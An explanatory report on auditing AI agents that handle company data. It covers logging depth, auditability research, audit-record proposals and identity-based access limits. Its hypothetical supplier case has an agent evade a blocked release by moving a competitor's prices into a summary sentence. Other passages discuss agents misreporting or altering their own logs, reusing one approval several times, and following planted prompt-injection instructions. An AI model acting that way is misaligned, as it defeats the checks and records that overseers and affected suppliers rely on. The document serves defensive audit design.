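# Auditing AI agents that release company data: access rights, logging depth and the limits of opacity

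## How an AI agent comes to release company data

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) connected to software that lets it read data and take actions over several steps. Companies use agents to search internal files, answer customers and write to suppliers. Each message an agent sends outside the company involves a release decision, which is the agent's choice to send, withhold or edit company data for a particular recipient. A manager can ask an employee about a doubtful release decision, but when an agent makes one, the company mostly has to rely on what its software recorded. This is because the agent runs on a black-box model, meaning staff can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read how it turns one into the other.

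Auditing an agent means checking whether it followed the company's rules. The auditors may work in security, compliance, data protection or internal audit, or for an outside firm. How much they can find out depends on choices engineers made long before anyone complained, mostly about the software around the model.

### Model, harness and tool call

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, states, "An agent is a model plus a harness." The harness is ordinary code. It determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is kept and when validation runs, according to the fuller definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026). The harness is the useful half of the agent for an auditor because the company can write records there without relying on the model to report on itself.

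To open a file or send an email, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*. The harness runs the operation and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

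Most of what an agent does therefore passes through code that the company controls. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The company's harness doesn't run these tools, so it can record only what Anthropic returns, which is a list of what ran and what came back.

### The supplier case

A hypothetical distributor uses an agent to handle 2,000 supplier requests a day. One of them goes wrong, and somebody could have recorded each step.

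1. Supplier B emails to ask for a demand forecast. The harness assembles the model's input from the email, the company's standing instructions and the list of available tools. It can record the sender, the time, the model version and the assembled text.
2. The model emits tool calls, and the harness opens three files: a forecast, an order history and a purchasing sheet that contains supplier A's prices. Here the harness can record the arguments, the contents returned and the access rights it used. Under delegation, where an agent acts for a person, the record names both. The file store can keep a log of its own.
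3. The agent drafts a reply with a table, and one column of the table holds supplier A's prices. The model emits a tool call to send it. The recipient and the draft are both available to record.
4. A release check, a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model, finds the price column and blocks the message. The check can record which rule it applied, in which version, and the result.
5. The harness returns the refusal to the model. The agent removes the column but leaves the prices in a summary sentence. A useful record would link this draft to the blocked one and keep any text in which the model worked through the change.
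6. The release check finds no price column and escalates the draft to an employee, who approves it. The approval tool can record the employee's name, the time and what the screen displayed.
7. The message goes out, and the mail server can log the delivery.

Supplier A complains the next day.

Microsoft's *Reinventing source-to-pay with agentic ERP* describes a Procurement Agent, in public preview, that reads suppliers' emails, summarises requested changes for staff to approve and drafts follow-ups on late orders. Microsoft, the vendor, reports that the agent automates half of the email traffic about purchase orders at Farmlands Cooperative, a farmer-owned supplier in New Zealand. Under Microsoft's instructions for its Supplier Communications Agent, staff review drafted emails before sending them, unless an administrator turns on sending without review, which is off by default.

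The error is also realistic. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 125 simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on essential material and hold back sensitive material it had retrieved. They counted a violation if at least one sensitive item reached the recipient. Average violation rates across nine models ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. For recipients outside the company, they ranged from 8.3% to 45.8%, with GPT-5 at 16.7%. Newer models have since replaced these, and every task contained sensitive material by design, so multiplying the rates by 2,000 requests a day would not give a reliable estimate of daily violations. Models that conveyed more of the essential content also tended to disclose more of the sensitive content, a finding that may last longer than the rates themselves. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate but conveyed only about half of what the recipient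 needed.

### What each company function has to establish

The complaint reaches several departments, and they need different things from the record.

Security staff have to establish what the agent read, what it sent and whether it is still releasing data. If the agent can still read the purchasing sheet, other replies from the same day may contain the same prices, so staff need to search all of that day's replies. The agent may also reveal information by combining sources. A forecast and an order history might each be harmless to share with supplier B, but a reply that draws on both might reveal something about supplier A. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can determine the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it.

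Compliance staff need to know what the company's rule prohibited. It may have banned sending one supplier's prices to another in any form, or only sending price columns. If it banned only price columns, the release check worked as written and the fault lies with the people who wrote it. Compliance staff also need to know which version of the rule applied that day and whether any rule covered a second attempt after a block.

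How data protection staff handle the release depends on whose data it contained. Supplier A's prices are commercial information about a business. If the files or the message also named a sales contact, the release may involve personal data, and the list of people to inform may change.

Internal audit has the least interest in this particular message, because its job is to find out whether the control works in general. Auditors pull blocked drafts from several months and check what became of each one, to learn how often a second draft got past the control and how quickly people gave approval. They cannot learn either from a log that holds only the messages that went out.

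An approval entry establishes only that somebody clicked, so it is not proof that the employee noticed the summary sentence. In an exploratory analysis, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions shown to them in permission prompts (40.3%). What reviewers see seems to matter a good deal. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant evidence at all. An employee who saw only the second draft, with no sign of the earlier block or of where the figures came from, had little chance of catching the problem. That is a reason to record what the approval screen displayed along with the approver's name.

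### Four steps of logging depth

Logging depth is how much information the company keeps about each decision. This report defines the four steps below for comparison, and no standards body has issued them. Each step adds to the one above it.

| Step | What it holds | What it would show in the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Event record | Who or what acted, when, and on which system | The agent used the file store and the mail system; an employee used the approval tool |
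| Action record | An event record plus the call's arguments, the data touched, the rule applied, the result and any approval | The names of the three files, supplier B as recipient, the block, the second attempt and the approver |
| Content record | The full text the agent received and produced, including files and messages | Both drafts, and the sentence that still held supplier A's prices |
| Reasoning record | The text in which the model works through a task before acting, or a provider's summary of it | Whatever the model wrote between the block and the second draft |

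When an agent sends an email, the body is an argument of the tool call, so it could count as either action or content. Long text like this belongs in the content record, and the action record holds only a reference to it.

With event records alone, the distributor could confirm little more than that its agent was active that morning. Action records would show that the agent had read a sheet with supplier A's prices, that a price rule had blocked its first draft, and that a second draft was approved and sent soon afterwards. They would not prove that the second draft contained the prices; somebody would have to read the message to check. The mail system may have kept a copy, which would settle supplier A's complaint without any content record from the agent. It would have no copy of the blocked draft, which never reached it. A reasoning record might suggest why the agent kept the prices in,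 if such text can be trusted.

Ordinary software already has a comparable scale. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, defines four audit levels: None, Metadata, Request and RequestResponse. Metadata records the user, time, resource and type of operation, slightly more than an event record. Request adds the body of the request, and RequestResponse also adds the body of the response. An administrator can set a different level for each kind of event. The distributor could do the same, keeping event records for calendar look-ups and content records for anything addressed to a supplier.

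Default settings matter because many companies will never change them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft industry convention for recording what AI software does, recommends logging a tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call. Logging the call's arguments and result is opt-in, as is logging the text of instructions, inputs and outputs, which the convention treats as sensitive and often large. A distributor that accepted these defaults might learn that its agent had called the email tool twice, but not who the recipient was or what either draft contained. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and keeping a reference in the log. This lets a company keep the content without showing it to everyone who reads its logs.

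### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a company reaches it when an auditor can determine whether the agent followed the rules and, if it broke one, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that judgment. The paper divides this property into five dimensions. Auditing means reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

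In the supplier case, auditing starts when supplier A complains. The distributor's engineers determined auditability much earlier, when they chose which fields the harness would record. The company's accountability depends on both, and auditors cannot recover a field that was never recorded.

Nian and colleagues describe a very similar example, in which an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log does not record that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent retried with modified content, or that a human approved the second attempt. They argue that an auditor cannot tell from such a log whether the run was clean or a retry circumvented the policy.

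They also show that a check against the record can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable because the record lacks a field the rule depends on. Suppose the distributor requires a senior buyer to approve any draft that follows a block. If the harness records approvals without the approver's role, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent's messages met that rule. More entries in the same format would not help, so the choice of fields deserves more attention than the volume of logging.

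Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules, those a machine can check from recorded fields, such as a rule that an approval must come before a message. This limit bears directly on supplier A, because "Do not reveal one supplier's prices to another, in any wording" is a rule about meaning. They leave such rules as an open problem, and they have not yet completed a full audit of any deployed system.

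### Three things that can be opaque

A decision is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot find out what happened, under which rule, or why. When someone calls an agent opaque, it helps to ask which part of it they mean.

They may mean the model's mechanism, the internal computation that led it to delete the column and keep the sentence. The distributor cannot read this computation, however detailed its logs are. Even a reasoning record preserves only text that the model produced, which is output rather than the computation itself.

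The company writes the criteria for release, partly as code in the release check and partly as instructions to the model. It may have good reason to keep them from suppliers, but they can also be unclear to the company itself. An instruction to "be careful with confidential information" leaves the model to decide what counts as confidential, so compliance staff have no exact rule to check the agent's message against.

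The agent's conduct includes which files it opened, what it tried to send, what the check blocked and what went out. Conduct is opaque only when nobody recorded it or the auditor has no access to the record. If supplier A asks about conduct and the distributor replies that its AI is a black box, the distributor has described the mechanism instead. Mechanism and conduct are easy to confuse. Booth and colleagues, for instance, ask how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. A harness can record actions, which are conduct, but intent is much harder to record because the nearest thing to a record of it is the model's own text.

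A company can make one of the three transparent while the others remain opaque. It can publish its release criteria but keep no usable log, or keep an excellent log of an agent whose instructions nobody can interpret.

There are four main positions on how much of an agent's activity a company's auditors should see. The first is to record everything the agent saw and did, because nobody knows in advance which details an inquiry will need. The second is to focus on narrow access rights and strict release checks, so that supplier A's prices never end up in a message to supplier B. Critics of heavy logging favor a third, which is to keep few records, because a log full of suppliers' prices can also leak. The fourth is to keep the agent's decisions hidden, because people who learn how it decides may use that to extract data from it.

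## The case for recording everything the agent saw and did

When supplier A complains, the distributor's auditors will ask questions that nobody had in mind when the engineers set up the log. They may ask whether supplier B requested the prices or the agent offered them unprompted, whether the employee had seen the blocked draft, and whether the figures came from that morning's purchasing sheet or from something the agent had read a week earlier. The company has to choose which fields to log before it knows which ones an investigation will need. The main argument for recording everything the agent saw and did is that the company can ignore records it doesn't need, but a missing record stops the investigation.

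Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under their principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. They ask developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This list covers all four steps of logging depth. They also ask companies that deploy agents to adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts on them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep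 the trail coherent.

According to Bengio and colleagues, Google gives similar advice but recommends logging intermediate reasoning only where feasible. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework would tie every step, from forming a plan to calling a tool, to a protected chain of evidence. These recommendations rest on expert agreement and existing practice, not on a comparison of investigations with and without such logs.

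There is better support for the claim that a company cannot recover a field it never recorded, unless the surviving text carries some trace of it. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log after an incident doesn't help much, because the signature proves only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed. They describe a partial remedy for systems in which several agents contribute to one text. The system embeds statistical signals in the text while generating it, and an auditor can use them to work out which agent wrote which part. In tests that removed every agent's identity, the method still attributed 21.51% to 24.45% correctly, against 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives. However, it works only if the company built in the signals beforehand.

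### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions from the verdict an auditor has to deliver, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The letters stand for the action, its context, the finding on compliance, the responsible party and the protection of the record, and each dimension supplies one of these elements.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metric | What it requires in the supplier case |
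|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | Share of relevant actions with any entry, and share of the necessary fields in those entries | The files the agent opened, the recipient and both drafts |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that appear in the record | The block, the second attempt and the approval |
| Policy checkability (ν) | Can the auditor decide whether the agent complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide | Every field on which the price rule depends |
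| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to the person who started the work | The agent, the approver and the person for whom the agent acted |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can the auditor trust the record? | A scale from 0 to 3: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed | Proof that nobody edited the log after the complaint |

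Action recoverability needs two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can omit actions or record too little about them. Suppose the supplier case contains six relevant actions (three opened files, two attempts to send and one approval) and an auditor needs five fields about each. A log with an entry for all six but only one of the five fields in each would score 1 for coverage and 0.2 for fidelity. A log that omitted the opened files but described the other three actions fully would score 0.5 for coverage and 1 for fidelity. Neither log would serve the distributor well, and counting entries would not reveal the missing detail in the first.

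More logging doesn't automatically solve one problem with lifecycle coverage. If the log has no approval entry, perhaps nobody approved the message or the approval tool failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might settle such cases, but they leave the measurement problem unsolved.

Evidence integrity comes last in the table, but the other four dimensions depend on it. If a manager can edit the log without leaving a trace, supplier A has little reason to accept anything in it. Nian and colleagues let each company set its own minimum score for each dimension and give no guidance on how high to set it, so the framework is more useful for finding gaps than for certifying an agent.

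### Proposition 1 and the missing version

A formal result on policy checkability applies to structural rules such as "a message drafted after the agent opened one supplier's prices may go to another supplier only if an employee approved that message". To decide whether the agent complied, an auditor needs to know which files the agent opened, who received the message, which version the employee approved and which version was sent.

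Proposition 1 holds that if a rule requires a field, and no step that could have supplied the field has it in the record, the auditor cannot decide the rule. In symbols, let π be the rule, F(π) the fields it requires and S(π) the steps that could provide evidence for it, of which there must be at least one. Let F̂(s, L) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from log L. Then:

If some f ∈ F(π) has f ∉ F̂(s, L) for every s ∈ S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

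The symbol ⊥ means that the rule is undecidable from the log. Deciding the rule requires recovering every field in F(π) from at least one step, so the rule is undecidable if any of those fields is missing from every step.

Now suppose the distributor's log records an approval by a named employee at 10:42 and an email to supplier B at 10:43, but not which version the employee approved. The agent had written two drafts by then and could have changed the text again after the approval. S(π) includes the opened files, the drafts, the approval and the email, and f is the approved version. No entry contains f, so the rule is undecidable, however many events the log holds. A version number in both the approval entry and the email entry would make it decidable.

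Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. That definition is stricter than an auditor would be in practice. If a complete log showed that nobody had approved anything, the auditor could find a violation without knowing any version.

The proposition alone supports recording the right fields, but not recording everything. A company with a complete list of its rules could record only the fields those rules require. The case for recording everything also depends on the list never being complete. Supplier A may rely on a contract clause that nobody turned into a rule, or the distributor may write a new rule after the complaint and want to know how often the agent would have broken it last year.

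Full text is most valuable here because auditors can extract information that nobody had defined as a field. The distributor checked releases only for price columns, but if it kept every message, it can now search the summary sentences as well. But the auditor could not tell from copies of both drafts alone which one was on the employee's screen, so a complete record also needs the links between its parts.

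### What happens between tool calls

An agent's log might include every tool call and still miss the cause of a bad release. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trace many failures to the points where the harness moves information between the model's current input, the stored transcript, long-term memory and the outside environment. They identify eight such transfers: reading something in, assembling the model's input, compacting it, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back and delegating.

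When a long task fills the space available for the model's input, the harness compacts older material into a summary, which can omit instructions that still apply. Shah and Kathrotia cite ConPACT, a set of tests in which compaction kept 17% of users' constraints on average. A buyer at the distributor might tell the agent in the morning never to quote supplier A's prices, and the summary might have dropped this by the afternoon. If the agent then quoted those prices, from the tool calls alone it would look as if it had disregarded the instruction, even though the instruction was no longer in its input. An auditor needs a list of the constraints before and after each compaction to tell whether the agent disregarded an instruction or no longer had it.

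Memory creates a gap in the rule from the previous example. Suppose the agent saves a note of what supplier A charges for a part, and the harness merges it with other notes and drops its source. A week later, the agent uses the figure in a reply to supplier B. It did not open a price file during that task, so checking the task's tool calls would reveal nothing wrong. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which merging removed the restrictions attached to a source in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with the authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

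When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the log may contain the email the sub-agent sent but not the request that led to it. The auditor needs the task, data and permissions that the first agent passed on, and what the sub-agent returned. The auditor also needs a record of any rollback after a failed attempt. In one study, cached data from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request.

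Shah and Kathrotia propose one record format for all eight transfers, with six groups of fields:

1. The type of transfer, its step and session, the harness's timestamp and a hash of the previous record. A hash is a short code computed from data, which changes if anyone alters the data.
2. Who or what acted, for whom and under which permission or approval, including how many times the agent has used that approval.
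3. Identifiers, hashes and labels for the information that went in. The labels state how far to trust the source and how confidential the information is.
4. The same details for the information that came out, with pointers to any full text in a separate store.
5. The checks that ran, their results, whether ordinary code or a model carried them out, and the instructions still in force.
6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers that tie the saved state of files, transcript and memory to the cached data on the model's server.

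The distributor could use the third and fourth groups to trace supplier A's price from the purchasing sheet through the agent's memory to the email. It could use the second group to check whether the agent had used one approval to send two messages.

### Why the model should not write its own log

In this design the harness writes every record to a store that the agent cannot modify. Shah and Kathrotia's reason is that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. It can do so without intending to deceive. If the distributor asked its agent to note every price it disclosed, an agent that didn't recognise the summary sentence as a disclosure would leave it out, and the log would be missing a disclosure that an audit needs to find.

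Two proposals for internet standards reach a similar conclusion about the limits of an agent's own records. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) allows agents with little or no verified identity to record themselves if the log is marked as self-recorded. For other agents, the draft recommends recording by an independent component, such as a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, because an agent could omit or alter its own records without detection. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that an agent's own records may be useful to its operator but cannot give a third party evidence the operator could not later deny.

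The principle has a practical limit. Ordinary code can test whether an order number survived compaction, but judging whether a paraphrased instruction kept its meaning requires a model. Shah and Kathrotia would let a model make that judgment and a fixed rule act on it, while the harness records the model's prompt and answer for an auditor to inspect.

Taking control of the log away from the model protects the distributor from its agent, but doesn't protect supplier A from the distributor, which controls the harness. Shah and Kathrotia exclude a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the store from their threat model. Kuehlewind and Birkholz go further by having the user's system, the agent and each outside service keep separate records that an auditor can compare. They accept that this fails if all the operators collude or a service refuses to record what happened.

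### A test on 240 runs

To test their format, Shah and Kathrotia built a version of it in Python and used it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were benign, and included approved sensitive actions, compactions, delegations and clean rollbacks, so a system that flagged everything unusual would have produced many false alarms. They put faults into the other 120, with 20 runs for each of six families:

- instructions planted in something the agent read, with a false indication of their origin;
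- constraints lost in compaction;
- restrictions lost when memories merged;
- reuse of an approval after a rollback;
- incomplete rollback;
- breaches of permissions or data labels by a sub-agent.

They compared their records with a log of tool calls only and with a log based on OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Benign runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the exact step |
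|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style log | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks by ordinary code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style log held no lasting record of approvals, so it led to false alarms about authorised actions. The log of tool calls avoided false alarms but missed reused approvals and anything that travelled through memory.

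Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. Without the details of each transfer's inputs and outputs, they traced only 48.3% of faulty runs to the right step. The figure was 65.0% without the approval and cache details, and 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons of each rewrite. These results agree with the lesson of Proposition 1, since the number of runs and events stayed the same and only the fields changed.

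The headline score of 98.3% needs more caution because the same two authors designed the record and chose the faults, and the six families of faults correspond closely to the fields in the record. The score measures how well the format catches the failures it was built to catch. It is weak evidence about failures nobody foresaw, which are the main reason for recording everything.

The 120 benign runs produced no false alarms, but they were not a random sample of real work. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2.5%, or 50 a day among the distributor's 2,000 requests. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the format needs broader testing on live workloads and on agents that operate web pages and desktop programs. They have not measured how well the model-based check on constraints works on real failures, or what it costs.

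### Record formats proposed in 2026

A company that wants to keep such records can choose from several proposals that cover different things, but none is an established standard for agents. Sharif's format and the architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Submission doesn't imply that the IETF has adopted or endorsed a draft. Each draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The architecture is due to expire on 19 November 2026 and the format on 19 February 2027.

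| Proposal | What it covers | How it treats full text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia | Eight kinds of transfer inside the harness | Hashes in the record, text in a protected store where needed | Research prototype |
| Sharif | Tool calls, decisions, delegation, escalation and errors within a session | Bans raw inputs and outputs from the record and uses hashes | Individual Internet-Draft |
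| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Requests, actions, delegation and changes of permission across organisations | Prefers hashes for tool outputs, with encryption if the text is included | Individual Internet-Draft |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and human approvals | Prefers metadata to raw text | Open-source prototype |

Sharif's draft is the most specific about timing. It requires the software to write the record before anything runs if a policy check denies an action or escalates a decision to a person. A log written only afterwards may describe what happened, but it cannot prove that a check held the action back. For the distributor, a record written beforehand would be good evidence that the release check blocked the first draft.

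The draft is less helpful for showing which version of an email the employee approved. It has no separate record type for approvals. An escalation record may include a hash of what the employee received, and the record of an email call must include a hash of the call's parameters, but these hashes cover different data and wouldn't match even if the email were unchanged. The distributor would have to add a hash of the email itself to both records.

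The four record types in the architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz share an identifier, so an auditor can follow a request from the person who made it to the service that carried it out. Unusually, one type records changes in permission. This is useful because an agent may gain authority halfway through a task when somebody approves a step, and lose it when the approval expires. By following these changes in order, the auditor can establish what the agent was allowed to do at a given moment, which may differ from what it is allowed to do now.

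*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) is mainly about how an organisation chose, changed and approved its model. The trail it proposes would show the distributor which model version and instructions were live on the day of the complaint, who had approved them and whether anybody had waived a control. It would not identify the files the agent opened, and Nian and colleagues likewise note that its event types leave out tool calls, retries and hand-offs between agents. Such a trail complements a record of the agent's actions, because a fault in one message may come from a change that somebody approved months before. Ojewale and colleagues also caution that a trail establishes the order of events and not their causes, so the distributor would still have to investigate whether new instructions led to the disclosure.

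All four proposals raise concerns about copying full text into the log, so in practice recording everything means keeping a complete set of linked records and storing the text separately.

### What it costs to keep the records

Volume, the obvious objection to recording everything, looks like a small problem for the records themselves in the measurements so far. Shah and Kathrotia timed 20,000 transfers, leaving out any checks that need a model. Seven of the eight kinds of transfer had median times between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds, and the eighth, compaction, had a median of 81.6. The average record was 524 bytes. They also cite another system, Agent Flight Recorder, which added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

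Assuming each of the distributor's 2,000 daily requests involves 20 transfers, the company would write 40,000 records a day, or about 21 megabytes. That is less than 8 gigabytes a year. Recording them would delay each request by less than two milliseconds, even if every transfer took as long as a typical compaction. Checking a call before it runs takes longer, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds in the system Nian and colleagues describe, but a model usually takes a second or longer to respond. Storage does become noticeable at a much larger scale, with Shah and Kathrotia estimating half a terabyte a day for a million runs of a thousand transfers each.

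None of these figures includes the content. Text is fairly manageable, because the harness can store each passage once and refer to it by its hash, even if the model receives it many times. Images are harder to manage, because an agent that works by looking at a screen may produce hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes of screenshots over a thousand transfers, and the harness cannot fetch an old screen again once it has changed. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead of their trail as modest but give no measurements.

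Staff time may cost more than storage. Ojewale and colleagues expect systems in continuous use to generate millions of records, which people can use only with tools that filter, summarise and flag anomalies. Structured fields make these tasks easier. The distributor could search a year of records for every email whose text differed from the approved draft, without anyone reading the messages one by one, but staff would still have to design the search and follow up the results.

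Nian and colleagues respond to concerns about cost and privacy by recommending better-designed evidence, including selective recording, fields limited to what the rules require, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries. This advice is sensible, but it weakens the case for recording everything. A company that records selectively must again guess which details an investigation will need, and one that keeps only a hash of a message can check whether a copy matches the original but cannot recover the original text. Nian and colleagues do not establish which of these methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

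## The case for limiting access rights and checking what leaves

A complete record would help the distributor explain how supplier A's prices reached supplier B, but supplier B would still have the prices. Some security specialists would rather focus on preventing such leaks. On this view, the model can stay a black box as long as the agent has narrow access rights and ordinary code enforces and logs a release check on everything it sends.

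Limiting access rights and checking what leaves appeal to auditors because neither control depends on how the model reasons. If the agent that answers supplier B cannot open the purchasing sheet, neither a misread instruction nor text planted in an email can make it copy from that sheet. An auditor can confirm the restriction from a list of access rights, which is much shorter than a year of transcripts. But the restriction covers only the sheet, so the auditor also has to check old emails and the agent's memory in case they contain the same prices.

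MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, a report on a conference in October 2026, quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal recommended placing controls outside the model, in a gateway that monitors what goes in and out and can cut off access. Three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, gave similar advice that month. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they recommend minimal access rights and a strict list of permitted network destinations, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Their advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but companies that deploy agents can use it too.

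### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. The file store then treats the agent as that employee and lets it open whatever she can open. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, by the identity-software vendor Auth0, warns that a log may then appear to show that "user X did Y" when an agent did it. If a distributor's log shows that a buyer opened the purchasing sheet at 10:40, an auditor cannot tell whether she or her agent opened it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, objects that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability, particularly in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction afterwards.

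A company can also share one service account, a login for software, among several agents. The log then shows that software rather than a person acted, but not which agent. The account needs the combined rights of every agent that uses it, so an agent that only books deliveries may be able to read prices.

The third arrangement gives each agent its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would run an agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, under its own identity with rights for that job. For an agent that does a task for one person, he would add delegation, so that each request also carries that person's identity and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. If the buyer may open the purchasing sheet but the agent may not, the agent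 cannot open it for her.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What it can prove | What the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own credentials | The buyer opened the sheet | The buyer, or something with her login, opened it | Everything the buyer can reach |
| Shared service account | The service account opened the sheet | One of the agents sharing the account opened it | Everything that any of those agents needs |
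| Own identity with delegation | The supplier agent opened the sheet for the buyer | Which agent acted, and under whose authority | Only what both the agent and the buyer may reach |

The distributor's agent does not fit neatly into either of Thakker's two cases. It works for the business as a whole and handles requests from every supplier, so under its own name it would need the right to read every supplier's forecast. Delegation narrows that access if each supplier has a buyer and the agent acts for that buyer, but a buyer who deals with both A and B can still open both suppliers' files. The company therefore also needs to limit access for each task, and it can include that limit in a token.

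### A token exchange for supplier B's request

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets software use a service without holding the user's password. The software presents a token, a digital pass that sets out what its holder may do. RFC 8693, an extension published in 2020, describes how software can exchange one token for another with a narrower purpose. The new token can identify both the person whose authority the agent is using, in its subject claim (`sub`), and the agent itself, in its actor claim (`act`).

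When supplier B asks for a forecast, the exchange could run as follows.

1. The buyer responsible for supplier B has signed in, so the harness holds a token that names her. The agent has a token of its own.
2. The harness sends both tokens to the company's authorisation server, hers as the subject token and the agent's as the actor token. It asks for access to the file store, limited to supplier B's forecasts.
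3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy on whether this agent may act for this buyer. The buyer's token can include a claim that names who may act for her.
4. The server issues a new token that expires within minutes. Its main claims might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "buyer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "supplier-agent" },
  "aud": "file-store",
  "scope": "supplier-b:forecast:read"
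}
```

5. The harness presents the new token to the file store, which returns the forecast and logs both names. If the agent then asks for the purchasing sheet, the file store refuses, although the buyer could open it.

The distributor has to configure much of this itself. RFC 8693 doesn't specify which agents may act for whom, and it permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the buyer. A company that chose impersonation would be using the same standard, but its log would be as ambiguous as that of a company that shared passwords. Ordinary OAuth scopes can also be too coarse to separate supplier A from supplier B. NIST points to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, for more detailed permissions.

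A stolen token can also make the log misleading. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so the log might name the supplier agent when another program used its token. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly and work for only one service, and mentions DPoP, a protocol that makes the holder prove it has a secret key. Thakker would go further and put a proxy between the agent and the service, so that the agent never sees the credential.

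Even a valid token proves only that the server let the agent act for the buyer. She may have signed in on Monday and known nothing about an email that arrived on Tuesday night. For sensitive actions, Auth0 suggests sending a request to her phone and withholding the token until she approves. The log then records the request and whether she approved it, refused it or let it expire. An identifier for the agent's run links her answer to what the agent did next. Auth0 sells this service, but these records are useful evidence whichever company provides it.

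One approval can still authorise more than the buyer intended. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which agents that retried or resumed a task acted on a single approval several times, each time with a fresh single-use token. Every token was valid, so a check on tokens alone would have found nothing wrong. To prevent the repeats, the server that issued the approval had to keep a lasting count of its uses.

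### The confused deputy

Suppose supplier B writes, "Please send the forecast, and tell us how our prices compare." Supplier B has no right to see supplier A's prices, but the agent does, and it includes them in its reply. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The service behind the program receives only a valid request from the program.

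Better identification does not prevent this. The log would correctly show that the supplier agent opened the sheet for the buyer, and every access would be within the rules. The request could be innocent or a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent will read. On InjecAgent, a benchmark cited by Shah and Kathrotia, an agent followed such instructions in about a quarter of cases.

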